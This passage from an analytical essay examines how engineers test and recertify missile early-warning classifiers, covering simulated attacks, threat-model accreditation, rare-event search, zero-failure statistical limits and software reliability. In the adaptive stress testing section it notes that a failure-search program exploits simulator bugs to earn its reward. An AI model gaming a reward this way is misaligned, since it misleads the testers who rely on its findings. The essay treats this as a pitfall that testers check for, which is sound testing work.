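Besides counting alarms, engineers can use the operating record to compare this month's inputs with those from before certification, including the background brightness, the noise in each sensor and the number of objects in view. If the inputs have changed, engineers have good reason to test the classifier again, because its approval may not cover the new conditions.

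Engineers can also look at score margins, meaning how close non-attack scores come to the threshold. In the invented example, the highest non-attack score in a typical year would be about 4.7, just short of the threshold of 5. Scores above 4 would occur about 17 times a year. By counting these, engineers could notice a rising false-alarm rate long before the first false alarm. They could also estimate the rate itself if they knew how quickly scores become rarer towards the threshold.

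Neither method reveals misses. Classifiers A and B receive the same inputs in peacetime and have the same margins.

Suppose an update adds a filter that discards any infrared image with more than 50 hot spots, because in peacetime such images have always come from solar glare. The inputs stay the same, the margins widen and false alarms fall, but the filter would also discard images of a mass attack. Scores from real test launches would not expose the fault either, since each test produces only one or two hot spots. Those scores could still reveal a general loss of sensitivity, for example if every test launch scored lower after the update.

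### Does a quiet record breed overconfidence?

Years of correct "no attack" outputs may lead people to trust a classifier too much. The example of A and B shows that it is a mistake to treat those years as evidence that the classifier can detect an attack. There is little public evidence on whether operators and officials make this mistake.

Some of the evidence concerns officials' confidence that they could handle false alarms safely, which is different from confidence that the system would detect an attack. After a false alarm in November 1979, the State Department adviser Marshal Shulman wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about handling them disturbed him, according to the National Security Archive. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, assured President Carter in 1980 that human safeguards left "no chance" of an irretrievable action. The Stanford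 scholar Scott Sagan later argued that defence officials had persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof. Brown could have been entirely right that a false alarm would not start a war even if the system was poor at detecting attacks.

Those years were not quiet either, since officers held about seven display conferences a day. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) describe a fictional warning operator in 2028 who has also experienced false alarms, which illustrates the worry but doesn't test it. To test the claim, researchers would have to ask real operators how likely the system is to detect an attack, and see whether their answers rise with each year that passes without an attack.

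We have some evidence of how officials responded to false alarms. Until June 1980, the duty officer at the US bomber command had to alert the crews at any indication of an attack. After the false alarms that month, the command told him that, under most conditions, he should first compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors. This in effect raised the threshold for an alert, which should prevent some needless alerts but might delay the response to a real attack if one of the two data streams had failed.

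Brown's trust in human judgement also depended on a record without attacks. In 1979 and 1980, officers rejected every false alarm that reached them. An officer who would reject any alarm, true or false, would have had the same perfect record. In their report, Hart and Goldwater praised the controllers for recognising the false data of June 1980. They also asked, but did not answer, whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that began with similar stray data.

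## Can a simulated attack stand in for a real one?

Even a crude simulated raid would expose a filter that discards every image with more than 50 hot spots. Engineers could paint 200 plumes onto one image, run it through the updated software and see that it issued no alert. The plumes would not need realistic brightness or movement, because the fault depends only on their number.

Simulation is well suited to finding gross faults like this one. Using it to estimate a detection probability is much harder, because the result depends on whether the simulated missiles are as bright, fast and well disguised as those an adversary would launch.

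### How engineers build a simulated attack

A simulated attack starts with a threat model, a computed description of an adversary's missile, its flight and what sensors would see of it. Analysts build it from intelligence, such as photographs of the missile and sensor data from its test flights, and fill the gaps with engineering estimates. They can check the model against real data only where a sensor has recorded the real thing in flight, which rules out missiles that have never flown and decoys that their owner is saving for a war.

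Engineers then compute the trajectory from thrust, mass, gravity and air resistance. The physics is well understood, so most of the error comes from the numbers in the threat model, and small errors grow along the path. On an efficient 10,000-kilometre flight, a 1 percent error in the missile's speed when its motor burns out moves the impact point by roughly 430 kilometres. Test flights check this step well for ballistic missiles but less well for gliders, whose path depends on how the adversary has programmed them to manoeuvre.

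The next step is the signature, meaning what the missile adds to the sensor's data. For an infrared satellite, engineers compute how much heat the plume gives off at each moment and how much of it the air absorbs. For a radar, they compute the echo. Its power *P* depends on the distance *R* and on the radar cross-section σ, a measure of how strongly the object reflects:

*P* ∝ σ/*R*⁴.

If a warhead reflects only a quarter as much as engineers assumed, the radar will detect it at 71 percent of the expected distance, for example at about 2,100 kilometres instead of 3,000. If the warhead is approaching at seven kilometres a second, that shortens the warning by about two minutes. Engineers can check a radar signature against a recorded flight of the same missile, but they can't check the decoys' signatures against a flight that carried none.

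The background on an ordinary day is the easiest part of an attack to simulate accurately, because the sensors record it constantly. Engineers can still choose recordings that are too clean. A real attack might also have a background that nobody has recorded, such as one full of jamming and nuclear explosions.

Engineers also have to convert the scene into the raw data that the sensor would produce, including blur, noise and overloaded pixels. They can check this conversion by pointing infrared sensors at stars of known brightness and radars at satellites of known size. Those checks work for a few objects at a time and provide less evidence about crowded or blinding scenes.

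Finally, the data go into the warning software. Ideally, engineers run the operational code on the operational computers, an arrangement they call hardware in the loop. A copy on a laboratory machine is cheaper but may behave differently. In 2025 the US Missile Defense Agency asked firms how they ensure accuracy when they convert radar algorithms from Matlab, a language for engineering calculations, into the languages of operational systems. Engineers can check for conversion errors without a real attack by giving both versions the same inputs and comparing the outputs.

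In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the simulator has to supply data as fast as the real sensor would. DOT&E reports that the agency has sometimes struggled to maintain a real-time test set-up that can handle more complex models of threats and defences. Simplifying the scene can help the simulator keep up, but it removes some of the load that a mass attack would put on the computers. In 2025 the agency held a trial event that exposed many integration problems before formal ground tests began.

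Errors can also arise when models are combined. Suppose the satellite and radar models each have a small timing error, and together these errors make one launch appear at times several seconds apart in the two data streams. The correlation centre might then count two missiles, even though each model is accurate enough by itself. In *System-Level Accreditation Challenges for the Ballistic Missile Defense System Models and Simulations*, a briefing from the missile-defence test team, Dent and Parsons warn that a small disturbance in one element can grow during an engagement. Guidance from DOT&E therefore puts more weight on validating the integrated whole than on validating every component.

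### Synthetic, mixed and replayed attacks

Engineers can replace some of these computed steps with recordings.

| Form of test | Signature | Background | What it tests best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully synthetic scene** | Computed | Computed | Attacks and conditions that nobody has recorded | Any part may be wrong |
| **Synthetic signal in a recorded background** | Computed | Real | Whether an attack would stand out from real clutter | Signal and background may affect each other |
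| **Replayed surrogate event** | Real | Real | Whether an update still detects known launches | Only covers events that have happened |

Replay is the most convincing check that an update has not made the classifier worse at something it could already do. Engineers run last year's launches through the new software and compare its results with those of the old software. But the archive may favour easy launches. If the sensor's computers kept full data only when the old software reported something, the archive lacks the launches that the old software missed, which are the ones on which a better version could show an improvement.

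Engineers can also build a simulated raid from real plumes by shifting 200 recorded launches in time and overlaying them. This would test whether the software can follow 200 tracks, but not how the sensor responds to 200 plumes at once, because the sensor recorded each plume separately.

The mixed form has a close parallel at border crossings. A radiation portal monitor is a large detector that screens passing vehicles for smuggled nuclear material. Real smuggling is rare, but portals produce hundreds of thousands of nuisance alarms a year from harmless sources such as naturally radioactive cargo and recent nuclear medicine patients. *The use of artificial neural networks in PVT-based radiation portal monitors* (2008) attributes these alarms to the common plastic detectors, which sense radiation well but identify its source poorly. An alarm based on the total count therefore can't separate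 harmless cargo from weapons material.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed ERNIE, a program that applies machine learning to data from existing portals. LLNL's *Lab technologies continue to protect the nation* credits ERNIE with dramatically reducing the burden on border agents. Fewer nuisance alarms do not show that a classifier would still detect hidden weapons material.

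Because real positive cases are so scarce, developers of learned portal classifiers typically use simulated ones. To make a mixed case, engineers take the recording of an ordinary truck and add the radiation that a hidden source would have contributed. Suppose that the portal recorded *b* counts and that a simulation gives an average of *m* extra counts from the source. Radiation counts follow a Poisson distribution, so the engineers draw a random number with mean *m* and add it:

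*y* = *b* + Poisson(*m*).

If the truck's own counts follow Poisson(β), then *y* follows Poisson(β + *m*), because the sum of two independent Poisson variables is also Poisson. A real source in the same truck would produce the same distribution, as long as the engineers have *m* right and the source and its packaging don't change β.

Suppose a hypothetical portal records an average of 2,500 counts from an ordinary truck and raises an alarm at 2,750. A simulated source that adds an average of 300 counts will set off the alarm 83 percent of the time. If dense cargo absorbs a third of the radiation from a real source, that source will add an average of only 200 counts, and the portal will detect it 17 percent of the time. Engineers who relied on the simulated source would overstate the detection probability almost fivefold, even if they used real trucks, real background and correct statistics.

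Engineers can catch this mistake in portals by driving a real radioactive source through the detector. Mirion, which makes radiation detectors, claims that its neural network, trained only on simulated radiation spectra, also works on measured data. Outsiders could test that claim. Nobody can compare a simulated nuclear missile attack with a real one.

Insertion works almost as well for infrared satellites, because light from a plume adds to light from the background. The exceptions are when thick cloud hides the plume or the plume is bright enough to overload the sensor. Radar is less suitable because its software aims new pulses partly according to earlier echoes. A recording from a quiet day contains none of the follow-up pulses that the radar would have aimed at a missile, so engineers have to simulate those as well.

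### The test at Clear, Alaska

The closest public case to recertification by simulation is a test of the early-warning radar at Clear, Alaska. In April and May 2025, after engineers installed an upgrade called Advanced Object Classification, the Space Force's training and readiness command ran an operational test using modelling and simulation. According to the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), the test was meant to evaluate whether the upgraded radar was effective, suitable and survivable. DOT&E approved the test plan but did not observe the test.

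The upgrade sorts objects after a missile's motor burns out and before re-entry, when a warhead may be travelling with decoys, debris and spent rocket parts. A radar that confuses them can miscount a raid, but it classifies objects only after detecting them. The test at Clear was therefore relevant to one part of the warning chain and had little bearing on whether NORAD would recognise an attack.

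The Missile Defense Agency describes Advanced Object Classification as a set of 37 algorithms that uses machine learning to improve the overall result. That description comes from its notice about version 1.1, published while the agency was still looking for firms to develop that version. The spring test was presumably of version 1.0, and the agency does not say whether that version had a learned component, so it would be wrong to cite the test as an example of recertifying a learned classifier. Still, the notice is better evidence that learned programs have reached, or will soon reach, a radar used for strategic warning than the general statements about AI in nuclear command.

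The Missile Defense Agency says the upgraded software needs no change to the radar's hardware, waveforms or pulse scheduling. That should make replay easier, because recordings from before the upgrade still resemble what the radar would collect after it. Engineers could run the same recordings of real satellites, debris and test missiles through the old and new software, but they would still need to simulate an enemy warhead surrounded by decoys. DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looking to upgrade algorithms to improve object classification* reports that the agency wants better accuracy against missiles with such countermeasures, which are also the cases with the fewest recordings.

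DOT&E's public report does not give the results of the test. In a notice to contractors, the agency mentions that the government found "minor algorithm opportunities" for improvement while testing and fielding version 1.0. This suggests that the testers found no serious problem, though the agency would be very unlikely to disclose one there. Without the scenarios, the error rates and the evidence for the simulation's validity, outsiders can conclude only that officials considered a simulated test an acceptable way to evaluate the change.

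Version 1.1 may raise a new problem for recertification. The agency wants it to have a classification database that operators can reconfigure without recompiling the software, so that they can respond to a new threat without going back to the developer for "software updates, assessments, or other modifications". That would help if an adversary deployed a new decoy, but editing the database can change which objects the radar labels as warheads, just as rewriting the code can. A review board that orders a new test only when the code changes will miss such edits.

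### Old threat models and missing accreditation

DOT&E's criticisms of missile-defence simulation apply to the whole defence system, including the early-warning radars, and not to the Clear test in particular. Since 2021, DOT&E has reported that adversaries develop missiles faster than the United States develops targets and threat models to represent them. Its *Test and Evaluation Resources* extends this finding to weapons in general. For example, recent US Navy programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated.

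Intelligence agencies know the most about an adversary's missiles. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2019) found that they had not validated the threat models that the Missile Defense Agency built to test its own weapons, partly because it gave them little insight into how it used their assessments. GAO warned that flaws or bias in the models might therefore go undetected. The Missile Defense Agency was also receiving assessments late because a surge in foreign missile activity had overextended the analysts. The Department of Defense accepted GAO's recommendations, including the one on validating threat models.

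Accreditation has been patchy too. Defense News' *Is the Missile Defense Agency shooting blind on contracts?* cites an older GAO count that found 30 percent of the agency's models for one homeland-defence programme were accredited, and 14 percent for a programme to improve discrimination between objects. DOT&E has since found that independent accreditation is proceeding faster but significant gaps remain. It wants accreditors to confirm that simulations can represent current missiles, electronic attack, countermeasures and realistic raid sizes.

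Raid size needs separate attention because tracks can merge and processors can overload in a large raid. If developers leave these effects out of the simulation and an official accredits it based on single launches, a simulated raid will tend to confirm the assumption that misses are independent.

The Missile Defense Agency was developing an all-digital simulation of the entire defence system, but it withdrew the money in the 2024 fiscal year and did not restore it in 2025. Sherman (2025) reports in *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap as MDA pulls funding* that the test office, DOT&E, objects that nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool. One reason is that tests using real equipment in real time are slow. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, so such a test can fit in at most 48 complete attacks a day. An all-digital simulation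 could run far more if its models were simple enough or its computers fast enough.

DOT&E also recommends "parametric" threats, which let testers vary a missile's features instead of relying on one best estimate. This seems to be its most useful proposal for a warning classifier. Suppose analysts think a new missile's plume is 60 percent as bright as an older one's, but are unsure. Engineers can simulate plumes at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent and find the brightness at which detection starts to fail. If it fails at 20 percent, the uncertainty may not matter. But if it fails at 50 percent, the certificate depends heavily on one intelligence estimate, and officials should know that before they sign it.

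### Inside and outside the range of real launches

Accreditation has to rest on both verification and validation, which are easy to confuse. Dent and Parsons define verification as checking whether developers built the simulation they specified, and validation as checking how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. A perfectly verified simulation can be invalid if its developers correctly implemented a wrong specification.

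Validation means comparing the simulation with something real. DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual that also covers missile defence, prescribes a cycle of predicting a result, testing it live and refining the model. It requires testers to set criteria for acceptable performance and uncertainty at the start. The order matters because engineers can almost always adjust a model to fit a launch afterwards, and that launch then no longer provides an independent test.

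Missile tests offer regular opportunities for such predictions. The Missile Defense Agency collected data during two Minuteman III tests in February and May 2025. In June its new long-range radar in Alaska tracked a target built to resemble an intercontinental missile. Engineers who had published their predicted plume brightness or radar echo in advance, at least within the agency, would have learned from each launch how accurate their predictions were.

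IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, recommends formal statistical tests for comparing live and simulated data. These tests are better than comparing two graphs by eye, but a small sample can make a poor simulation look acceptable. Classifier A reports an attack when its score reaches 5. Suppose a simulator predicts an average score of 6 for a certain missile, and ten real launches average exactly 6. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true average runs from about 5.4 to 6.6. Despite the exact match, the detection probability could be anywhere from 65 to 95 percent.

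More launches would narrow the range, but only for missiles similar to those launched. Suppose two simulators both reproduce every observed launch, and all the missiles in those launches had motors that burned for at least a minute. An adversary then builds a missile that burns for 40 seconds. One simulator predicts an average score of 5.8, which means classifier A would detect 79 percent of the new missiles. The other predicts 4.2, which means it would detect 21 percent. The existing launches give engineers no reason to prefer either simulator.

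Engineers who defend extrapolation can reply that a good simulator uses physical laws as well as old data, and that the laws of gravity and heat radiation still apply to a new missile with a faster-burning motor. This argument is strong when the simulator uses well-tested physics and the inputs are known. It is weaker when developers have simplified the physics to save time, or when the new weapon has a feature they left out, such as an additive that dims the plume.

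Extrapolation can also be hard to notice. The combination of missiles and weather in an intercontinental raid would lie far outside the record, even if each missile resembled one that sensors had already observed and the weather was ordinary. Dent and Parsons call the lack of a real reference for such conditions the greatest obstacle to validating missile-defence simulations.

Under the 2024 manual, testers must validate a simulation for the intended part of the system's operating range before accrediting it. On a strict reading, they could not accredit a simulation of a mass nuclear attack by comparing it with live data on the whole event, because no such data exist. They can validate parts of the simulation and argue that the parts combine correctly, but that argument is a judgement about physics and software that no live test has confirmed.

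Dent and Parsons propose accrediting a simulation for a specific written use, such as assessing US defences against strategic missiles from "country A", rather than for every threat and condition. If the evidence does not support that use, testers would narrow the wording further or postpone it to a later test. This is more honest than a blanket approval, but testers may keep narrowing until none of the well-supported uses covers the attack that the warning system exists to detect. Even the example is very broad, since country A might fire one old missile or several hundred new ones.

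DOT&E's 2025 findings suggest that the gap between simulated and real performance will remain hard to measure. The Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate one new capability, but validating simulations requires realistic flights that supply reference data. In December 2024, DOT&E rejected the agency's overall test plan because it lacked the resources for future flight tests. Funding for new instrumentation ships has since resolved one of the main objections, but the agency doesn't expect the ships to be fully operational until fiscal years 2030 and 2031. DOT&E gives no public figure for how much real detection rates differ from simulated ones.

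### Training and testing on one simulator

A learned classifier needs many examples of attacks, so its developers may have to take them from a simulator. If testers then use the same simulator to measure the classifier's detection probability, the classifier can score very well by recognizing features of the simulated data that a real attack would lack.

Suppose the simulator places the centre of every plume exactly in the middle of a pixel because that was convenient to program. Real plumes can fall anywhere in a pixel. A classifier trained on the simulated attacks might learn to identify missiles by their centred hot spots. Developers might follow good practice and hold back 10,000 simulated attacks for the final test, and the classifier might detect 99 percent of them because they contain the same flaw as the training attacks. It could still miss most of the missiles in a real attack.

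The problem is easy to express. Let *p*ₛ be the detection probability for simulated attacks and *p* the one for real attacks. Then

*p* = *p*ₛ + *e*,

where *e* is the error due to the difference between the simulator and the world. With 10,000 test attacks, engineers can know *p*ₛ to within about 0.2 percentage points. Ten million attacks would shrink that uncertainty to almost nothing and leave *e* exactly where it was. How many attacks a test needs, and how well they represent the possible ones, are further questions about *p*ₛ.

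Rule-based programs can have the same problem. If engineers choose a threshold because it works well on simulated plumes, and then test it on more simulated plumes, they will overrate it whenever those plumes are too bright. The analysts who supply signatures for the classifier's database may also supply them for the test. If they overestimate a missile's brightness, the database and the test will contain the same error, so the test won't reveal it.

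Testers can make the test less circular by using a second simulator built by a different team. A classifier that relies on centred hot spots would probably do badly on it, which would be a useful warning. Testers can also leave whole types of real missile out of development, then check whether the classifier detects them. Neither method removes errors that everyone shares. For example, if none of the available intelligence covers a new decoy, both teams will leave it out of their simulators.

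Simulations are often more reliable for comparing two versions of a classifier than for estimating the detection probability of either. If the simulated plumes are 20 percent too bright, both versions will look too good, but the difference between them may still be roughly right. This is useful for recertification, where the question is often whether an update has made the classifier worse. The comparison fails when the update makes the classifier depend on something the simulator represents badly. For example, if simulated plumes flicker too regularly, a new version that recognises missiles by their flicker would gain a false advantage over the old one.

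### Searching for rare failures

A good classifier might miss only one simulated attack in 30,000. Engineers who pick attacks at random would need an enormous number of runs to find enough misses to study. Rare-event methods are designed to find misses in fewer runs.

One such method is importance sampling. Suppose a simulator represents the total disturbance to a missile's signal, from sources such as noise and cloud, by a number *x* drawn from N(0,1). The classifier misses the attack when *x* is 4 or more, which happens in about one run in 32,000. Engineers would need about 3.2 million runs to estimate that rate to within about 10 percent by ordinary random sampling.

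They can instead draw *x* from N(4,1), so that half of the runs produce a miss. They then correct for having made misses so common by giving each one a weight, equal to its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one:

*w*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) = e^(8 − 4*x*).

The estimated miss probability is the sum of the weights of the misses divided by the total number of runs. In this example, about 450 runs give the same accuracy as 3.2 million random ones.

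The estimate still depends on *f*, the distribution that the simulator's developers chose. If real disturbances have a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1, the real miss probability is about one in 2,300, nearly 14 times the simulated one. Importance sampling would need only 450 runs, compared with 3.2 million for random sampling, but both methods would give the same wrong answer. Simulator errors are especially harmful here because rare misses come from the tail of the distribution, where the fewest real data are available to check it.

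Adaptive stress testing answers a different question, namely how a failure is most likely to happen. Engineers have used the method on software that warns pilots of mid-air collisions. A search program controls the disturbances at each moment of a simulation, for example by adding noise to one sensor or delaying a message from another. It receives a reward for making the system fail and loses points for choosing improbable disturbances. In mathematical terms, it looks for the sequence *x*₁, …, *xₙ* that maximises

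log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂) + … + log *p*(*xₙ*),

subject to the condition that the classifier misses the attack. (When each disturbance depends on the earlier ones, the terms become conditional probabilities.) After each attempt, the program uses the outcome to choose better disturbances.

The search might find that a two-second loss of satellite data during the brightest part of the burn, followed by one late radar message, is enough to make a warning classifier miss a launch. Engineers can replay that sequence, find and fix the cause, and add the sequence to the tests for every later version. Such a failure may be more useful than a detection probability with four decimal places, because engineers can examine it without trusting the simulator's estimate of how often it occurs.

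Testers have to check that the failure is real. A search program will exploit any weakness that earns a reward, including bugs in the simulator, so it may hide a missile by triggering a sensor reading that could not occur in reality. Testers can expose such cases by recreating the sequence with recorded background data or on the real hardware.

An unsuccessful search is weaker evidence than a successful one. The program may have stopped too early, or the failure may depend on something the simulator cannot represent. If the developers left out decoys, for example, the search will never find a decoy that defeats the classifier. The search also penalizes improbable disturbances, which suits weather and equipment faults better than a human opponent, who would choose a disturbance because it works, however rare it is in nature.

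## How many test attacks are enough, and what carries over when the model changes?

A search program looks for disturbances that cause a miss, so the share of its runs that end in a miss does not estimate the miss probability. To estimate that probability, engineers have to draw attacks at random from a range of possible attacks and count how many the classifier misses. Even if it misses none, they can calculate an upper limit on the miss probability, much as they can calculate one on the false-alarm rate from a record with no false alarms.

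### The limit from tests without a miss

Suppose that a classifier misses a fraction *p* of attacks and that engineers run *n* independent tests. The chance that it detects every attack is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent, as for false alarms, gives the limit:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a classifier goes through 300 tests without a miss, we can be 95 percent confident that its miss probability is below 1 percent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1 percent takes 3,000 tests without a miss. Each test has to be a whole attack, from the first plume to the final report, so a simulated raid of 300 missiles counts as one test.

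One miss raises the limit from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so engineers would need about 4,700 tests instead of about 3,000 to claim a miss probability below 0.1 percent. If they repair the fault that caused the miss, they have a new program, and strictly they should start counting again from zero.

The limit also applies only to the average over the attacks that engineers drew. A classifier could pass 3,000 tests and still miss every attack of one kind, if that kind made up less than about one in 1,000 of the draws. An adversary who knew about this gap could exploit it every time, though it might never matter in a system that faces only accidents.

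### Attacks that the tests leave out

Coverage, *c*, is the share of the probability of all possible attacks that the test scenarios represent. The overall miss probability has two parts:

P(miss) = *c* × P(miss | represented) + (1 − *c*) × P(miss | not represented).

Tests without a miss limit the probability in the first part to 3/*n*. They provide no limit for attacks outside the scenarios, so a cautious engineer assumes that the classifier misses all of those:

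P(miss) ≤ *c* × 3/*n* + (1 − *c*).

With 90 percent coverage, increasing the number of tests from 3,000 to 300,000 lowers the limit only from 10.1 percent to 10.0 percent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly suggest in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an engineer can get a conservative estimate by assuming that a system fails whenever an assumption behind its evaluation is false.

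To claim a miss probability below 1 percent on this basis, engineers need coverage above 99 percent, however many tests they run. At 99.5 percent coverage, about 600 tests are enough. If coverage is 90 percent, engineers would do better to spend money on new threat models than on more runs, because raising coverage to 95 percent would halve the limit.

Treating every unrepresented attack as a miss may be too pessimistic. A classifier that detects nearly all the represented attacks will probably detect some of the others. If engineers could show that it detects at least half of them, the limit would fall from 10 to 5 percent, but they would need evidence from outside these tests, such as the physics of rocket plumes.

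The larger difficulty is that nobody can measure the coverage, *c*. It is a judgement about what another country would launch, and an adversary who learned what the tests omit could choose an attack of that kind. The formula is most useful for showing how strongly a claim depends on this judgement. A certificate that cites 3,000 tests without stating *c* does not establish a definite miss probability.

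### When 300 runs count as ten

The 3/*n* limit also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose engineers run each of ten threat models 30 times, varying the weather and sensor noise, for a total of 300 runs. If the classifier's success depends almost entirely on the brightness of the missile's plume, all 30 runs of one threat model will have the same result. The engineers then effectively have only ten independent tests, so the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26 percent, instead of 1 percent.

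Most cases lie between these two extremes. Survey statisticians use a formula for the effective number of observations in clustered data:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Here *m* is the number of runs per threat model, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs from the same threat model. Putting *n*ₑ into the limit shows roughly how much this correlation weakens it.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of tests | Limit on miss probability |
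|---|---|---|
| **0** | 300 | 1% |
| **0.1** | 77 | 4% |
| **0.5** | 19 | 14% |
| **1** | 10 | 26% |

Even a weak correlation of ρ = 0.1 quadruples the limit. If the classifier detected every attack, engineers can't estimate ρ from the results, because the results don't vary, but they can look at the scores instead. If the scores for each threat model are close together but differ widely between threat models, the extra runs are mostly repeats.

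Results can also depend on the order of the tests, for example when one failure corrupts the software's memory and causes the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which the chance of a failure depends on whether the previous run failed. Under this model, a classifier could miss 10 percent of attacks in the long run, but in long streaks, with 99 percent of misses followed by another. It would get through 300 consecutive tests without a miss about 65 percent of the time. If the results were independent, it would practically never do so.

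Salako and Zhao find that a perfect test record sometimes justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. A plausible reason is that a few isolated failures would show that the results don't come in streaks. They also find cases in which assuming that test results are independent does no harm. Engineers can remove some of the dependence between results by restarting the software before each test and shuffling the order, but the tests would still cover only ten threat models.

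### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of this kind of testing. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just met this requirement would fail, on average, about once every ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

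Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, also reject the idea of shortening testing by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Using data from six experimental programs, they calculate that finding the last fault that mattered would still take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine the outputs by vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will almost never fail together. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

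Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They calculate that if someone with no prior opinion watches a program run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will run for at least another 1,000 hours without one. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would need to have watched a billion. Someone who claims a million hours after testing for only 1,000 must have been almost convinced of that figure before the test began.

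Continued debugging doesn't close the gap. In their data on a command and control system, total testing time grew almost 12-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later repairs improve the program less.

These arguments may not fully apply to a warning classifier. Much of the waiting time in Butler and Finelli's calculation arises because flight-control software may process ten inputs a second. They acknowledge an exception for a system that receives inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the waiting time falls from 1.1 million years to 16 days.

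Detecting a nuclear attack is close to this exception because attacks are extremely rare. If attacks came once in 1,000 years, a miss probability of 0.1 percent would mean one missed attack in a million years. Engineers could run the 3,000 tests needed to support that probability in about two months, even at half an hour per test on a single set-up. False alarms are more like the flight-control case, because the classifier makes millions of decisions a year and could raise a false alarm in any of them.

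Test time is therefore a smaller obstacle to a claim about detection than Littlewood and Strigini's other condition, that the test cases be statistically representative of the inputs in real use. These classifiers have never received inputs from a real nuclear attack, so there is nothing to compare the test cases with.

### Adding other evidence cautiously

Engineers usually know things about a program beyond its test results. They may have analysed its code or used parts of it elsewhere for years. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible range of the miss probability, and few people could defend one.

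In conservative Bayesian inference, the engineer states only a belief that the evidence supports, such as "I am 80 percent sure that the miss probability is at most 0.01 percent". The method then gives the most pessimistic answer that any prior distribution consistent with that belief would produce. Littlewood and Strigini helped develop it themselves, so it is more an attempt to get as much as possible from limited evidence than a rebuttal of their 1993 argument.

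Suppose that an engineer has confidence θ that the miss probability is no higher than a goal, ε, and wants to show that it is no higher than a less strict bound, *b*. In the worst case, a good classifier only just meets the goal and a bad one is only just worse than the bound, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. After *n* tests without a miss, the confidence in the bound is at least

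θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

With a goal of 0.01 percent and a bound of 0.1 percent, an engineer who starts out 80 percent sure the classifier meets the goal needs about 1,730 tests to be 95 percent sure it meets the bound. One who starts at 50 percent needs about 3,270, and one who starts at 10 percent needs about 5,710. Good prior evidence can roughly halve the number of tests needed, but it doesn't replace testing.

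How cautious the method is also depends on its other assumptions. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note that a prior distribution chosen to be pessimistic for one claim may not be pessimistic for another. They also cite work showing that small departures from independence can change the results significantly. The formula above assumes that the tests are independent and come from a representative set of attacks, so an engineer who is unsure whether the set is representative has to account for that doubt separately.

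### How nuclear engineers test reactor protection

A reactor protection system monitors a nuclear reactor and shuts it down when conditions become dangerous. Like a warning classifier, it rarely needs to act, so engineers have to judge it mainly by how it responds to simulated emergencies.

A well-known example is at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. A government minister told Parliament that its computer-based primary system would protect against all faults and its non-computerised secondary system against "the less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). In another answer, a minister said that inspectors would not consent to the use of the primary system's software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe for its use (Hansard, *Sizewell B*).

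Testing contributed to that case. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes tests planned for the second half of 1992 on a representative set of the equipment, using test apparatus from Rolls-Royce and Associates.

Engineers later ran 395 statistical tests on the software of a data processing and control system at another British station, Dungeness B, and saw no failures. The formula above, with 2 percent in place of 5 percent, gives 98 percent confidence that the failure probability is below about 1 percent, which is a useful but modest result for such careful work.

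Nuclear engineers can also explain where their test cases come from. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes choosing inputs such as temperature, pressure and steam-generator level based on the accident sequences in a plant's risk model. That model may be wrong, but it covers accidents such as pipe leaks, which nobody times to defeat the software. Missile-warning engineers using this method would need a risk model of an adversary's decisions.

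Even with these advantages, the nuclear industry limits what it claims from testing. Littlewood and Strigini cite a draft British guideline that bars anyone from assuming a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting even that figure would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. A study group advising Britain's nuclear safety regulator found that only "quite modest" levels of software reliability can be demonstrated. Its report, Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998), *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, recommends that safety cases not depend on higher levels.

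Engineers do not treat statistical tests as sufficient by themselves, either. EDF Energy (2024) describes a British approach that combines a review of how well the manufacturer developed the system with separate, independent checks, which can include statistical testing. Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. For a warning classifier, such a number seems achievable for a stated set of attacks, but not for all possible attacks.

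### What an old version's record is worth

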